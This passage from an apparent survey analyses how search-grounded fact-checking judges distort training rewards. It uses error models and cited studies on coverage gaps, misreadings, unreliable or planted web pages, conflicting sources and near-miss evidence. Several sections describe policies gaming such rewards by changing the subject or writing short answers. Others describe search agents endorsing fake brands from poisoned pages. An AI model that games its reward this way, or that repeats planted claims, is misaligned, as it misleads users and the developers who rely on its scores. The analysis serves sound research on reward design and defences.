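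Using full pages reduces this problem, since a long article about Ma will cover many things that ChatGPT left out. The problem should be worse for open questions, where two good answers can have little in common. For example, one response about why the Roman Empire fell could discuss taxes and another could discuss plague, and pages that match the first may not help check the second.

Training can also go through the prompts up to four times, and the judge uses the same ten or fewer pages for a prompt each time, even though the policy has changed. Training makes errors that contradict those pages rarer, but errors on other subjects can survive or spread. The broad drop in unsupported claims suggests that this didn't happen much in 2,000 steps, but a longer run would give it more time.

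Fixed pages fit a contradiction-based reward better than a support-based one. A judge that required support would penalize true details that ChatGPT hadn't mentioned and the search had missed, and the policy would learn to write about whatever ChatGPT had covered. Binary RAR doesn't penalize a true detail for being absent from the saved pages. The policy's wording also can't influence the search, which took place before the policy wrote anything, but it still affects which eight passages the judge reads.

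Dropping prompts with fewer than three reliable pages removes the subjects on which the judge would be least useful, but these are often obscure subjects on which a model is most likely to invent things. The policy therefore has to learn caution on well-documented subjects and apply it to obscure ones. The results on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, suggest that it can do this for short questions.

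## How far does retrieval limit the accuracy of the reward?

Dropping prompts with too few reliable pages removes many subjects that a judge can't check. But even a famous cellist's life includes details that no search can confirm or refute. These gaps affect support-based and contradiction-based rewards in opposite ways, as a simple calculation with made-up numbers can illustrate.

### A small model of the errors

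Let $c_1$ be the probability that the judge retrieves decisive evidence about a true claim, and $c_0$ the same probability for a false claim. Let $a$ be the probability that the judge reads decisive evidence correctly. We assume that sources are accurate, that a misreading reverses the verdict, and that a claim without decisive evidence stays unsettled.

| Rule | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
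| Support-based: chance of earning credit | $c_1 a$ | $c_0(1-a)$ |
| Contradiction-based: chance of passing | $1-c_1(1-a)$ | $1-c_0 a$ |

The policy learns from the gap between the two columns. If the gap is zero, replacing a false claim with a true one earns nothing on average. With $a = 0.9$, the numbers are:

| Chance of finding evidence | Rule | True claim | False claim | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
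| $c_1 = 0.6$, $c_0 = 0.6$ | Support-based | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| $c_1 = 0.6$, $c_0 = 0.6$ | Contradiction-based | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| $c_1 = 0.6$, $c_0 = 0.2$ | Support-based | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| $c_1 = 0.6$, $c_0 = 0.2$ | Contradiction-based | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

When evidence is equally easy to find for true and false claims, the two rules have the same gap but make opposite errors. The support-based rule denies credit to 46% of true claims, and the contradiction-based rule passes 46% of false ones.

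In practice, $c_0$ is probably much lower than $c_1$. A wrong birth year conflicts with every page that gives the right one, because a person has only one birth year. An invented hobby or friendship usually conflicts with nothing, because pages rarely say what a person didn't do. Lowering $c_0$ to 0.2 barely changes the support-based rule's gap but cuts the other rule's to 0.12. The two gaps always differ by $c_1 - c_0$.

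These values seem plausible. In the sample that Song and colleagues labeled by hand, search snippets supported 55% of claims and contradicted 2.8%. Nobody knows how many of the claims were false, but if 10% to 20% were, the snippets supported about 61% to 69% of the true claims and contradicted 14% to 28% of the false ones.

A low $c_0$ also makes the contradiction-based rule very sensitive to misreadings. With $c_1 = 0.6$ and $c_0 = 0.2$, its gap shrinks to 0.04 if the judge reads 80% of decisive evidence correctly, and to zero at 75%. Below 75%, true claims fail more often than false ones, because the judge finds more evidence about them that it can misread. The support-based rule still has a gap of 0.40 at 75%.

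### What each rule encourages a policy to write about

A policy can also raise its reward by writing about something else. Suppose that the judge finds decisive evidence for 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones on a well-documented subject, but only 20% and 5% on an obscure one. With $a = 0.9$ again:

| Claim | Support-based: chance of credit | Contradiction-based: chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
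| True, well-documented subject | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| False, well-documented subject | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| True, obscure subject | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| False, obscure subject | 0.005 | 0.955 |

Under the support-based rule, replacing a false claim about an obscure person with a true one raises the reward by about 0.18. Replacing that true claim with a true claim about a well-documented subject raises it by another 0.63. The rule therefore gives the policy a stronger incentive to switch to well-documented subjects than to correct false claims.

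Amatya and colleagues give more examples of answers that change the subject, as the ones about garden designers and the Shaolin Temple did. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model moved on to the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa, and the precision term was 0.67. When asked about the artist Kubota Beisen, it wrote about Japanese art of the period and named Hokusai and Hiroshige, and the precision term was 0.74. When asked about Alexandre Hohagen, it explained where the name comes from and got 0.75. The model probably had this habit before the training, but scores like these would reinforce it.

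The contradiction-based rule slightly favors obscure subjects. In the table, an invented claim about an obscure subject passes more often than a true claim about a well-documented one. But this bias is much weaker than the support-based rule's, since moving a true claim between the two kinds of subject changes its chance of passing by only 0.07. The difference might be one reason why VeriScore training made answers less useful in Tong Chen and colleagues' experiments, while Binary RAR training largely didn't.

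If the evidence store has nothing about a prompt's subject, every response gets the same score and the policy learns nothing under either rule. Partial gaps do more harm because responses can then differ in how much they say about the parts the judge can check.

### When every claim has to pass

Suppose that a judge applies Binary RAR's all-or-nothing rule to ten claims, checking each independently, with $c_1 = 0.6$, $c_0 = 0.2$ and $a = 0.9$. The response passes with probability $0.94^{10}$, or about 0.54, if all ten claims are true, and with probability $0.82^{10}$, or about 0.14, if all ten are false.

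That gap of 0.40 is much wider than the 0.12 for a single claim, but few responses are entirely false. If only one of the ten claims is false, the chance of passing is 0.47, so inventing one claim lowers the policy's average reward by 0.07.

A response with five true claims passes 73% of the time and one with 30 passes 16% of the time, because each additional claim gives the judge another chance to misread something. This would push even a policy that never wrote anything false towards short answers, as happened with Binary RAR. By contrast, expected precision under the support-based rule is 0.54 for a response made up of true claims, whatever its length.

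Real errors aren't independent, however. A judge that confuses someone with a namesake will get many claims wrong at once, and because errors cluster this way, more long responses are judged without any errors than the calculation would give. Binary RAR's judge also reads the whole response in one pass instead of checking each claim.

### Following evidence from the store to the verdict

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) measures how often evidence gets lost and how often the judge misuses it. It tests a fact-checker on a fixed set of 293 claims and does not train a policy. Of these claims, 193 came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, which contain statements that people wrote to be checked against Wikipedia. The statements in FEVER 2.0 are deliberately tricky. The other 100 came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers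 had examined.

In the basic version, the system uses the claim as its only query. It combines keyword search with a search by meaning, ranks up to 40 candidates and passes at most eight passages to a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model labels the claim as supported, refuted, having conflicting evidence or lacking enough information. If the cited passages don't seem to justify a verdict, a set of rules then changes it to "not enough information".

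Pavlíček and colleagues checked the same claims against two kinds of evidence store. The small stores contained little besides the evidence that human annotators had used. The store for each Wikipedia set held about 50 passages, and the store for each AVeriTeC claim held the annotators' notes. The full collections contained 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and 72,768 archived web documents. The table shows where the system lost the evidence for claims it got wrong. It excludes Wikipedia claims that have no annotated evidence.

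| What happened | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing from the store | 0 | 37 |
| Evidence in the store but not retrieved | 0 | 28 |
| Evidence retrieved but dropped before judgment | 2 | 3 |
| No valid reply from the judge | 4 | 2 |
| Evidence reached the judge, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

The two columns aren't perfectly comparable. For AVeriTeC, "evidence" in the small stores means the annotators' notes, while in the full collections it means the web pages they cited. The judge can also receive a page without the relevant passage, and other pages can settle a claim when a cited one is missing.

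### What goes wrong after retrieval

With the small stores, 56 of the 62 errors happened after the judge had received everything the annotators considered necessary. In 33 of them, the claim had a clear answer but the system returned "not enough information".

The model itself gave that answer in 15 of these cases. For example, it had a passage calling *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film but didn't count this as evidence against the claim that it is a horror film. For some AVeriTeC claims, it identified the story as coming from a satirical website but still required evidence about the event itself.

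The rules caused the other 18. One of them requires an extra check when a claim reports what somebody said, and it looks for words such as "said" and "declared". It treated "35% of revenue goes to states" as a report of speech because it took "states" for a verb. On AVeriTeC, the rules together reduced accuracy from 71% to 65%. (Answering "refuted" every time would have scored 66%.)

In the small model every misreading reverses the verdict, but some of these errors are abstentions. The counts for the two Wikipedia sets imply that, when the judge received complete evidence and gave a valid reply, its final verdict was right for 101 claims, "not enough information" for 11, and the opposite of the truth for 12. About 10% of the verdicts were therefore reversals, the same rate as in the small model, and another 9% were abstentions.

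When the judge abstains, a claim earns no credit under a support-based rule but passes a contradiction-based one. Abstentions therefore make the reward less accurate for true claims under the first rule and for false claims under the second. With these rates and the same $c_1 = 0.6$ and $c_0 = 0.2$, the gaps are 0.47 and 0.10 instead of 0.52 and 0.12, so the abstentions make little difference.

### What a full collection adds to the problem

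Moving to the full collections lowered accuracy by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. On Wikipedia, almost none of the loss came from claims that could be supported or refuted with evidence from the encyclopedia. The judge received complete evidence for those claims less often but was right about nearly the same number of them, perhaps because other passages gave it enough information.

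The loss came from the 65 claims whose correct label was "not enough information". The system got 49 of these right with the small stores but only 14 with the full Wikipedia. Of the 51 errors with the full Wikipedia, 48 were labels of "supported" or "refuted". The small stores often had nothing about the claim's subject, which made abstaining easy. The full Wikipedia had pages about the subject, and the judge based its verdict on them.

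Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether evidence the annotators had missed justified some of these verdicts. If most were guesses, coverage gaps do more harm than in the small model. Suppose a judge guesses on three quarters of unsettled claims and labels half of those "supported". A false claim then earns credit 32% of the time under a support-based rule, up from 2%. Under an all-or-nothing contradiction check, a response with ten true claims passes 9% of the time, down from 54%.

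AVeriTeC provides more direct evidence that $c_0$ is lower than $c_1$. With the full collection, the system recognized 14 of 21 supported claims but only 20 of 66 refuted ones. With the small stores, it had recognized 17 of the supported claims and 42 of the refuted ones. These rates are rough, because there are few supported claims and the rules rejected some correct verdicts. But somebody had already debunked the refuted claims. Usually nobody has debunked a false detail about a minor official, so evidence against it should be even harder to find.

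Adding the missing pages to the collection wouldn't be enough to restore the lost accuracy, because accuracy also fell on claims whose cited pages were all there. Of the 99 claims whose annotations cite a web page, 60 had at least one cited page missing from the collection, and correct verdicts on these fell from 38 to 23. On the other 39, correct verdicts fell from 26 to 13. The judge received all the cited pages for only six of those 39 claims.

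### Does more searching help?

Pavlíček and colleagues also tried three ways of searching more. In the first, the model decides after each search whether it has enough evidence, and can search up to three times. In the second, the model plans up to three questions and can follow up on each. In the third, an agent picks its own searches and decides which passages to read.

| Search method | Evidence store | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
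|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | Small | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% | 1.0–1.1 |
| One search | Full | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% | 1.0–1.1 |
| Repeat if needed | Full | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 2.3–2.7 |
| Planned questions | Full | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% | 4.6 |
| Agent | Full | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% | 7.7–10.9 |

None of the methods recovered the loss. The agent outscored the other methods on AVeriTeC, but its six-point lead could easily be due to chance. It also gave the judge complete evidence less often than a single search did. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 54.2% and the single search 55.7%. In a rerun with more stable model settings, the first method gained between one and four points but used more than twice as many model calls.

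These results come from one small model with no special training in search, and the main comparison has only about 100 claims from each source. Better-trained searchers such as OpenFC may find some of what these methods missed.

The experiment also shows how noisy a single verdict can be. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the single search on the full collections, the judge received an identical request for 292 of the 293 claims but changed its verdict on 32.

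### The same biographies with less evidence

A developer can choose a smaller evidence store because a copy of Wikipedia is faster and more predictable than live search. Amatya and colleagues measured the effect of this choice by rechecking biography claims that VeriScore had already checked on the web. They used the same language model, but its evidence was 25-word passages that a keyword search had picked from the subject's article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia.

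The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. For the untrained Llama model, switching from web search to the article passages reduced the average number of supported claims per biography from 12.0 to 5.5, and precision from 35.1% to 14.0%. Web search also supported nearly every claim that the article supported.

In the small model, if a web search finds decisive evidence for 60% of true claims, the article would supply it for about 24%, so a true claim would earn credit 22% of the time instead of 54%. A policy could raise that chance by making the kinds of claims encyclopedias record, such as birthplaces and job titles, and leaving out those that only a newspaper or a university website would mention.

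Switching from web evidence to Wikipedia didn't affect all models equally. Two of the trained models scored slightly below the untrained one with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia. The new lead was statistically significant for the model trained with Xilun Chen and colleagues' method. If the choice of evidence store can change how models rank, it may also change how responses rank within a GRPO group.

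The checker sometimes missed support that was in the article. On claims where the two human annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed only 78% of the checker's "no support" verdicts. Better retrieval within the article, or a better reader, would have found the support for some of the remaining claims.

### Obscure people and recent events

An obscure subject may have a Wikipedia article that says very little. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) presents test prompts about rivers, natural disasters and cars, sorted by the subject's popularity. For each rare subject, the researchers also collected every Wikipedia page that links to it, because the subject's own page usually held too little to check an answer reliably. These pages also help with namesakes, since a link identifies which of two people or places the text refers to.

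Other subjects have no page. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) examines a system that answers questions about pictures by searching Wikipedia and a related database. People reviewed 1,200 of its wrong answers. In 26% of them, the collection had no page on the subject, and in another 12% the system failed to retrieve a page that did exist. The system was right 74% of the time about subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month, but only 41% of the time about those with fewer than 100. Missing pages probably don't explain the whole gap, because the language model itself is likely to be more accurate about popular subjects. The system also differs from a judge because it answers questions instead of assessing claims.

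Search engines can also be worse at finding obscure subjects, even when the collection covers them. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) discusses retrievers that turn text into lists of numbers and look for similar lists. On simple questions about named people and things, these retrievers did much worse than BM25 and worked mainly for names that were common in their training data. A judge that relies on such a retriever may miss an obscure person's page that would settle a claim.

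For recent events, the evidence may not exist yet. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) gives the example of the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. Facebook was removing posts that said so in April 2020 and allowed them again in May 2021, after the idea had begun to attract serious attention. A judge searching at those two times could have reached different verdicts on the same claim.

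Lu and Setiawan estimated how much evidence was available when people made the claims in AVeriTeC. They kept only the pages they could date to on or before the day of the claim. This left at least one piece of evidence for 45% of the training claims and 63% of the development claims. These are lower bounds, because they had to leave out many pages that had no reliable date.

A model with no extra training judged 78.2% of claims correctly using only evidence from before the claim, and 84.4% using all the evidence. Lu and Setiawan attribute about half of this difference to hindsight, and the rest comes from how little evidence the filter left. The two scores hardly differed on QuanTemp++, another collection of claims, but only 4% of its evidence came from after the claim. A fact-checker's score on old claims may therefore overstate how well it would judge a policy's statements about last week's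 news.

### Specialist claims and other languages

Outside biographies, claims are longer and harder to match with a search result. Song and colleagues found that claims from GPT-4's explanations of everyday topics averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for claims from biographies. One claim in their data is that winning a championship in 1968 "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A judge can check that he won and that he had the reputation, but neither fact shows that the win strengthened the reputation.

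They also examined 80 claims from GPT-4o's explanations and its continuations of nonfiction books, half of them marked as supported. The supported ones read like encyclopedia entries. None of the unsupported ones had direct evidence against them, and settling many of them would take expertise or a large body of documents. For example, no single search result is likely to establish that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge. A support-based reward would discourage a policy from writing this kind of analysis even when it is sound, and a contradiction-based reward would let it write almost anything.

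Paywalls should widen the gap in specialist fields, because a judge that can't open a journal article can read only the abstract or a snippet. Nobody seems to have measured this effect directly. Some cited pages may be missing from the AVeriTeC collection because they were behind paywalls, but others may have been deleted or archived badly, and Pavlíček and colleagues don't separate these causes.

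A judge may do badly in languages other than English even when it has the right evidence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave two small models articles by professional fact-checkers, after removing the sentences that stated or strongly implied the verdict. The table shows how often each model recognized that a false claim was false. In the last two rows, the claims were translated into English.

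| Language of the claim | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Because each model received an article about the claim, these numbers mostly reflect $a$, the chance of reading the evidence correctly. With Llama as the judge, a contradiction-based reward would pass about four in five of the false Romanian claims despite having the right article. Translation recovers much of the loss, so the models' weakness in these languages probably causes much of it. But the claims differed between languages, and both models are small and date from 2024. Shah also scored only false claims, so the results don't measure how often the models would reject true ones.

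Even in English, Llama's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 55.8% when Shah removed 40% of the sentences most closely related to the claim. A judge used in training faces a similar problem whenever a search returns the right page but the wrong part of it.

The language a judge searches in can also change the evidence it finds. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) translates Wikipedia summaries of 485 well-known people from several languages and checks them against the English versions. Some of the content conflicted with English Wikipedia or wasn't in it. So even for people famous enough to have a page in every language tested, a judge that searches in Tamil could credit a claim that a judge searching in English would not.

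## What happens when the retrieved sources are wrong or beside the point?

Most search-grounded judges check whether a claim agrees with the text they retrieve, not whether that text is right. If a retrieved page is wrong, they can therefore reward a false claim and deny reward to a true one.

Suppose the only page a judge finds about Yo-Yo Ma gives his birth year as 1951. The policy writes four biographies that differ only in the year. Two give 1955, which is correct, and two give 1951. Binary RAR scores the correct pair 0 and the wrong pair 1, so their advantages in GRPO are −1 and 1, and the update makes the wrong year more likely. If all four biographies had given 1955, they would all have scored 0 and the policy would have learned nothing. A false page therefore mainly reinforces errors that the policy already makes some of the time.

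Policies learn from web pages too, so popular misconceptions are likely to turn up in both the policy's answers and the judge's sources, as GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA suggest. The judge also gives the same wrong verdict whenever it relies on a false page, so the error doesn't average out over a training run.

A judge can also go wrong when its sources disagree, or when an accurate source concerns something slightly different from the claim. Researchers have measured all of these problems in chatbots, search agents and fact-checkers, but not in a judge whose scores were used to train a policy. We therefore can't tell from their results how much bad evidence would distort a reward, even though they show how easily it misleads a model.

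### How often does a search lead to unreliable pages?

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, tested four chat assistants on 100 claims that professional fact-checkers had debunked. The claims covered health, climate change, US politics, local issues and the war in Ukraine. The assistants had web search switched on, and the researchers put each claim to them in six ways, three as a user who wanted to check it and three as a user who believed it.

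The researchers rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that covers about 8,000 sites. A Llama model then split each answer into claims and compared them with the cited pages, much as FActScore does with Wikipedia. The first two columns of the table leave out sites without a rating.

| Assistant | Sources rated credible | Sources rated unreliable | Conversations citing a disinformation site | Claims supported by any cited source | Claims supported by a credible source |
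|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% | 82.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 74.1% | 71.6% |

Unreliable sources were rare, but GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, so one conversation in seven still included a disinformation site. Judges face the same risk when they read many sources per claim. VeriScore reads up to ten search results for each one, and if 1% of results were unreliable, a claim with ten results would have about a one in ten chance of including at least one unreliable result.

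Bad sources are also concentrated in certain topics and answers. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. When Qwen Chat cited at least one unreliable source, such sources supported around 60% of the claims in the answer. GPT-4o cited unreliable sources slightly more often when the user seemed to believe the claim (2.7% against 1.8%), though the margins of error overlap. VeriScore's searches may resemble those of a user who believes the claim, since it uses the policy's claim as the query.

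These topics attract a lot of propaganda, so a judge checking biographies of cellists should retrieve fewer unreliable pages. But the claims about these topics were also unusually easy to check, because fact-checkers had already written about them. Nearly 90% of conversations with the two GPT models cited a fact-checking site.

Recent claims seem to be harder. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly asks chatbots about false claims in the news. In its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots repeated the false claim in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The rate rose partly because the chatbots stopped declining questions. According to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*, they declined 31% in 2024 and none in 2025, after gaining live web search. Among the questions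 they did answer, the error rate rose from about 26% to 35%.

Perplexity repeated the false claim 47% of the time in that audit, the second-worst result, but Vykopal and colleagues found that it cited the most credible sources. The two groups tested different claims. Vykopal and colleagues mostly chose old claims that keep coming back and that good sources cover, while a new rumor may have few reliable pages about it.

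Later results look better. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots in January. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard that used 30 questions based on recent falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots debunked about three quarters of the falsehoods and did better than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all the chatbots rejected the premise.

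These audits are small, and they used different questions, so they don't establish a trend. The 2025 percentages for individual chatbots are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 answers each, so one answer moves a chatbot's score by about three points. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, though NPR notes that a researcher at the University of Zurich found similar failure rates. A commercial chatbot in 2026 also probably reads sources better than the small open models that often serve as judges.

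### What does it cost to filter by site?

The simplest remedy is to let the judge see only trusted sites. This reduces coverage, severely so if the only trusted source is Wikipedia. A list of rated sites covers more, but unevenly. Vykopal and colleagues found that cited sources supported 86.3% of GPT-5's claims about health, or 82.3% when only credible sources counted. On local issues, the same restriction lowered the share from 82.7% to 63.9%. Many of the lost claims may be true but supported only by sites that nobody has rated. A judge that used this filter would give a policy an incentive to avoid local subjects.

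The ratings also have a regional bias. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used the same service in *WILDSEEK* to compare three newer assistants, and they warn that the service is limited to Western sources. The table gives their results for factual questions that people had asked chatbots.

| Assistant | Sources rated highly credible | Different sites retrieved | Factual accuracy without search | Factual accuracy with search |
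|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 802 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.2% | 4,950 | 0.867 | 0.916 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.1% | 5,844 | 0.878 | 0.852 |

GPT-5.4 had the most credible sources but gained almost nothing from search, while Gemini had the least credible ones and gained the most. Three models are too few to show that credibility ratings are useless, and Gemini had more to gain because it started with the lowest accuracy. But a rating describes a site's general record, so a highly rated newspaper can still get a date wrong. GPT-5.4 also relied on far fewer sites than the others. A judge that did the same would repeat any error on those sites across many verdicts.

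Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, took a different approach and trained a search agent to restrict its own searches. Their system, WebFilter, can use search operators to limit results to one site, exclude a word or set a date range. Its reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is wrong} \\ 0.4z + 0.2c + 0.4F_1 & \text{if this sum is above zero} \\ 0.1 & \text{if the sum is zero but a query used an operator} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

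A larger model sets $z$ to 1 if the answer is correct and $c$ to 1 if the operators helped. $F_1$ measures word overlap with a reference answer. The 0.1 encourages the agent to try operators before it has learned to use them well. It resembles the bonus for wrong choices that made OpenReward's judge search too much, but is much smaller relative to the reward for a right answer.

The share of queries with an operator rose from under 10% to over 75%. Average accuracy on six question sets rose by 2.0 points when the operator bonus was the only addition, and by 4.7 points when Dai and colleagues also rewarded operators that helped. Accuracy showed almost no change on one set and rose by about nine points on another.

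This is weak evidence that the agent learned to avoid false pages. The bonus covers any operator, including ones unrelated to choosing a source, and the questions were ordinary trivia that didn't test resistance to misinformation. The reward also needs a reference answer, so it can't score an open-ended biography. A developer could instead use the reward to train the judge on claims with known verdicts, as Wang and colleagues did with OpenFC. Restricted searches can also find nothing useful. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, the agent had to search the whole web after a search limited to Wikipedia failed.

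Filtering takes less work when the judge uses saved pages, as in Binary RAR, because the developer can check them once before training starts. With live search, a new page can appear during a run.

### Pages from other models, and pages planted to mislead

A judge retrieves evidence partly because its own memory may contain the same errors as the policy's. This protection fails if a similar model wrote the retrieved page. For example, the policy might invent a prize for Ma, and another model might have invented the same prize in an online article. The judge would then count the article as support.

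NewsGuard counted 966 AI-generated news sites in 16 languages in 2024, according to The Decoder, and NPR reports that propagandists use AI to produce more articles. But there seems to be no published measurement of how often model-written pages appear in a judge's search results. When they do appear, the judge may give them too much weight, because earlier research found that language models favor model-written text when passages conflict.

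Other pages are written to deceive. In March 2026, a television consumer program invented a fitness tracker and spread praise for it online, and several chatbots then recommended it. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. They tested ten search agents on 120 shopping questions, using a closed collection of web pages in which they had planted false claims about brands that don't exist. Some versions of the claims were bare assertions, while others seemed independently confirmed.

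Agents that came across a planted page endorsed the false brand between 27% and 69% of the time, depending on the agent and the version. Apparent confirmation made the deception harder to recognize. The agents' average score for identifying unreliable evidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 1.02 with bare assertions to 0.33 with the best-supported version.

When a prompt warned the agents about manipulation, they checked claims against independent pages 17% of the time instead of 2%, and most endorsed fewer false brands. But even with the warning, endorsements rose from 29% for bare assertions to 39% for seemingly confirmed claims. The warning also added 1.8 searches or page visits per question, increased token use by 24.5%, and made all ten agents' answers somewhat less useful. The same percentage increase in tokens would add about 82,000 tokens per response for VeriScore's judge.

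Letting the model reason for longer also helped, though it took even more computation. Extended reasoning lowered endorsements by 9 to 20 percentage points in the two models that Bi and colleagues tested with and without it.

Automated fact-checkers have a similar weakness, though their task differs from giving shopping advice. In *FACT2FICTION*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found that planted evidence can mislead systems that split a claim and search for each part, and that the defenses they tested didn't prevent this. A judge can be misled even if nobody targets it, because its searches can also return pages planted to sell a product or influence voters.

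### When sources disagree

If the judge finds one page that gives Ma's birth year as 1951 and another that gives 1955, VeriScore's rules make either year inconclusive, so neither earns credit. Binary RAR, applied literally, fails an answer that gives either year. Under both methods, the policy's safest choice is to omit the year. Such conflicts were rare in Song and colleagues' sample, but they are probably more common in politics and breaking news.

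A language model doesn't always follow these rules, however, and may simply pick a side. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open models choose. They gave each model two tables about an invented person, place or thing that differed in one detail, such as a birth date, and asked which value was right. Nothing in the tables could settle the question. The researchers then added a source to each table and measured how the probability of answer A changed:

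$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

For example, suppose a model gives the first date a probability of 50%. If this rises to 60% when the first date comes from a government office and the second from a social media user, $SP$ is 10 points in favor of the government.

The models had broadly similar preferences among sources. They favored government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When the options included the correct reply, that the question had no answer, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%.

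Repetition could overturn this ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against two agreeing social media accounts, or against one account whose table appeared twice:

| Evidence against the government source | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One account, with its table printed twice | 30.0 points |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 points |

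In the first two cases, every model switched to the social media answer. In the third, they kept the government's answer. The models therefore responded mostly to repeated text, not to the number of sources behind it. On the web, many sites copy the same news report or encyclopedia article, so a judge that reads ten search results may treat one mistake as several confirmations.

Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success by training a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to give the same answer with and without repetition and prompting it to consider credibility. In one comparison, this cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% while keeping 72.5% of the model's original preference for government sources.

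That training might not work on real search results, which differ in wording and often contain only part of the same story. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. And because neither value was true, the experiment can't show that favoring governments makes a judge more accurate. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more than the Russian newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. A rule that always ranked newspapers above individuals would have wrongly favored *Pravda*.

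A stricter remedy is to require two independent sources. If each page has a 10% chance of being wrong, two independent pages will both be wrong only 1% of the time, but if one copied the other, the chance is still 10%. The judge therefore has to find out where each page got its information, which takes more searching. Bi and colleagues' results suggest that false confirmation is easy to mistake for real confirmation.

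Requiring two supporting pages also strengthens a policy's incentive to avoid obscure subjects. Suppose the judge has a 90% chance of finding a supporting page for a true claim about a famous subject and a 20% chance for one about an obscure subject, with the same chances of then finding a second page. Requiring both pages lowers the chance of credit to 81% for the famous subject and 4% for the obscure one. The claim about the famous subject was 4.5 times as likely to earn credit as the obscure one, and is now about 20 times as likely.

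### True pages about something else

Source filters and corroboration can't help when a page is accurate but answers a different question. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent looking for the official winner of the Best Picture award. The agent finds a page about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake, and answers with that film.

Zhang and colleagues tested three search agents on four sets of 100 questions. They ran every question three times with added documents and three times without. The added documents were accurate, but they answered a closely related question that had a different answer. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average with the additions, and by as much as 17.3.

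Across the four sets, accuracy fell by about 9 points for Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5 mini but hardly changed for Gemini 3 Flash. On the set with the largest drop, both Tongyi's and Gemini's search results included the added documents for every question the researchers examined. Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 of 100 runs, while Gemini did so in only two. On another set, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, and in at least one case Gemini used the related answer as a clue.

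The documents also had more influence when they appeared late in a search. Tongyi adopted the related answer in 15 of 100 runs when the document appeared late and in 9 when it appeared early, though this difference could be due to chance.

A judge faces the same risk with claims. If the policy writes that a museum had two million visitors in 2023 and the judge finds a page that gives two million for 2019, it may count the claim as supported. If the page gives one million for 2019, the judge may count the claim as contradicted even if it is true. A search for a specific claim often returns text about a similar one, so this can happen without anyone planting misleading pages. It may explain some of the firm verdicts that Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checker gave on unsettled claims.

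Zhang and colleagues tried a prompt that told GPT-5 mini to keep the exact question in mind and state what each piece of evidence supports before using it. With this prompt, the model adopted the related answer 14.3% of the time, down from 20.7%. But its accuracy with the added documents rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so most of the lost accuracy didn't come back.

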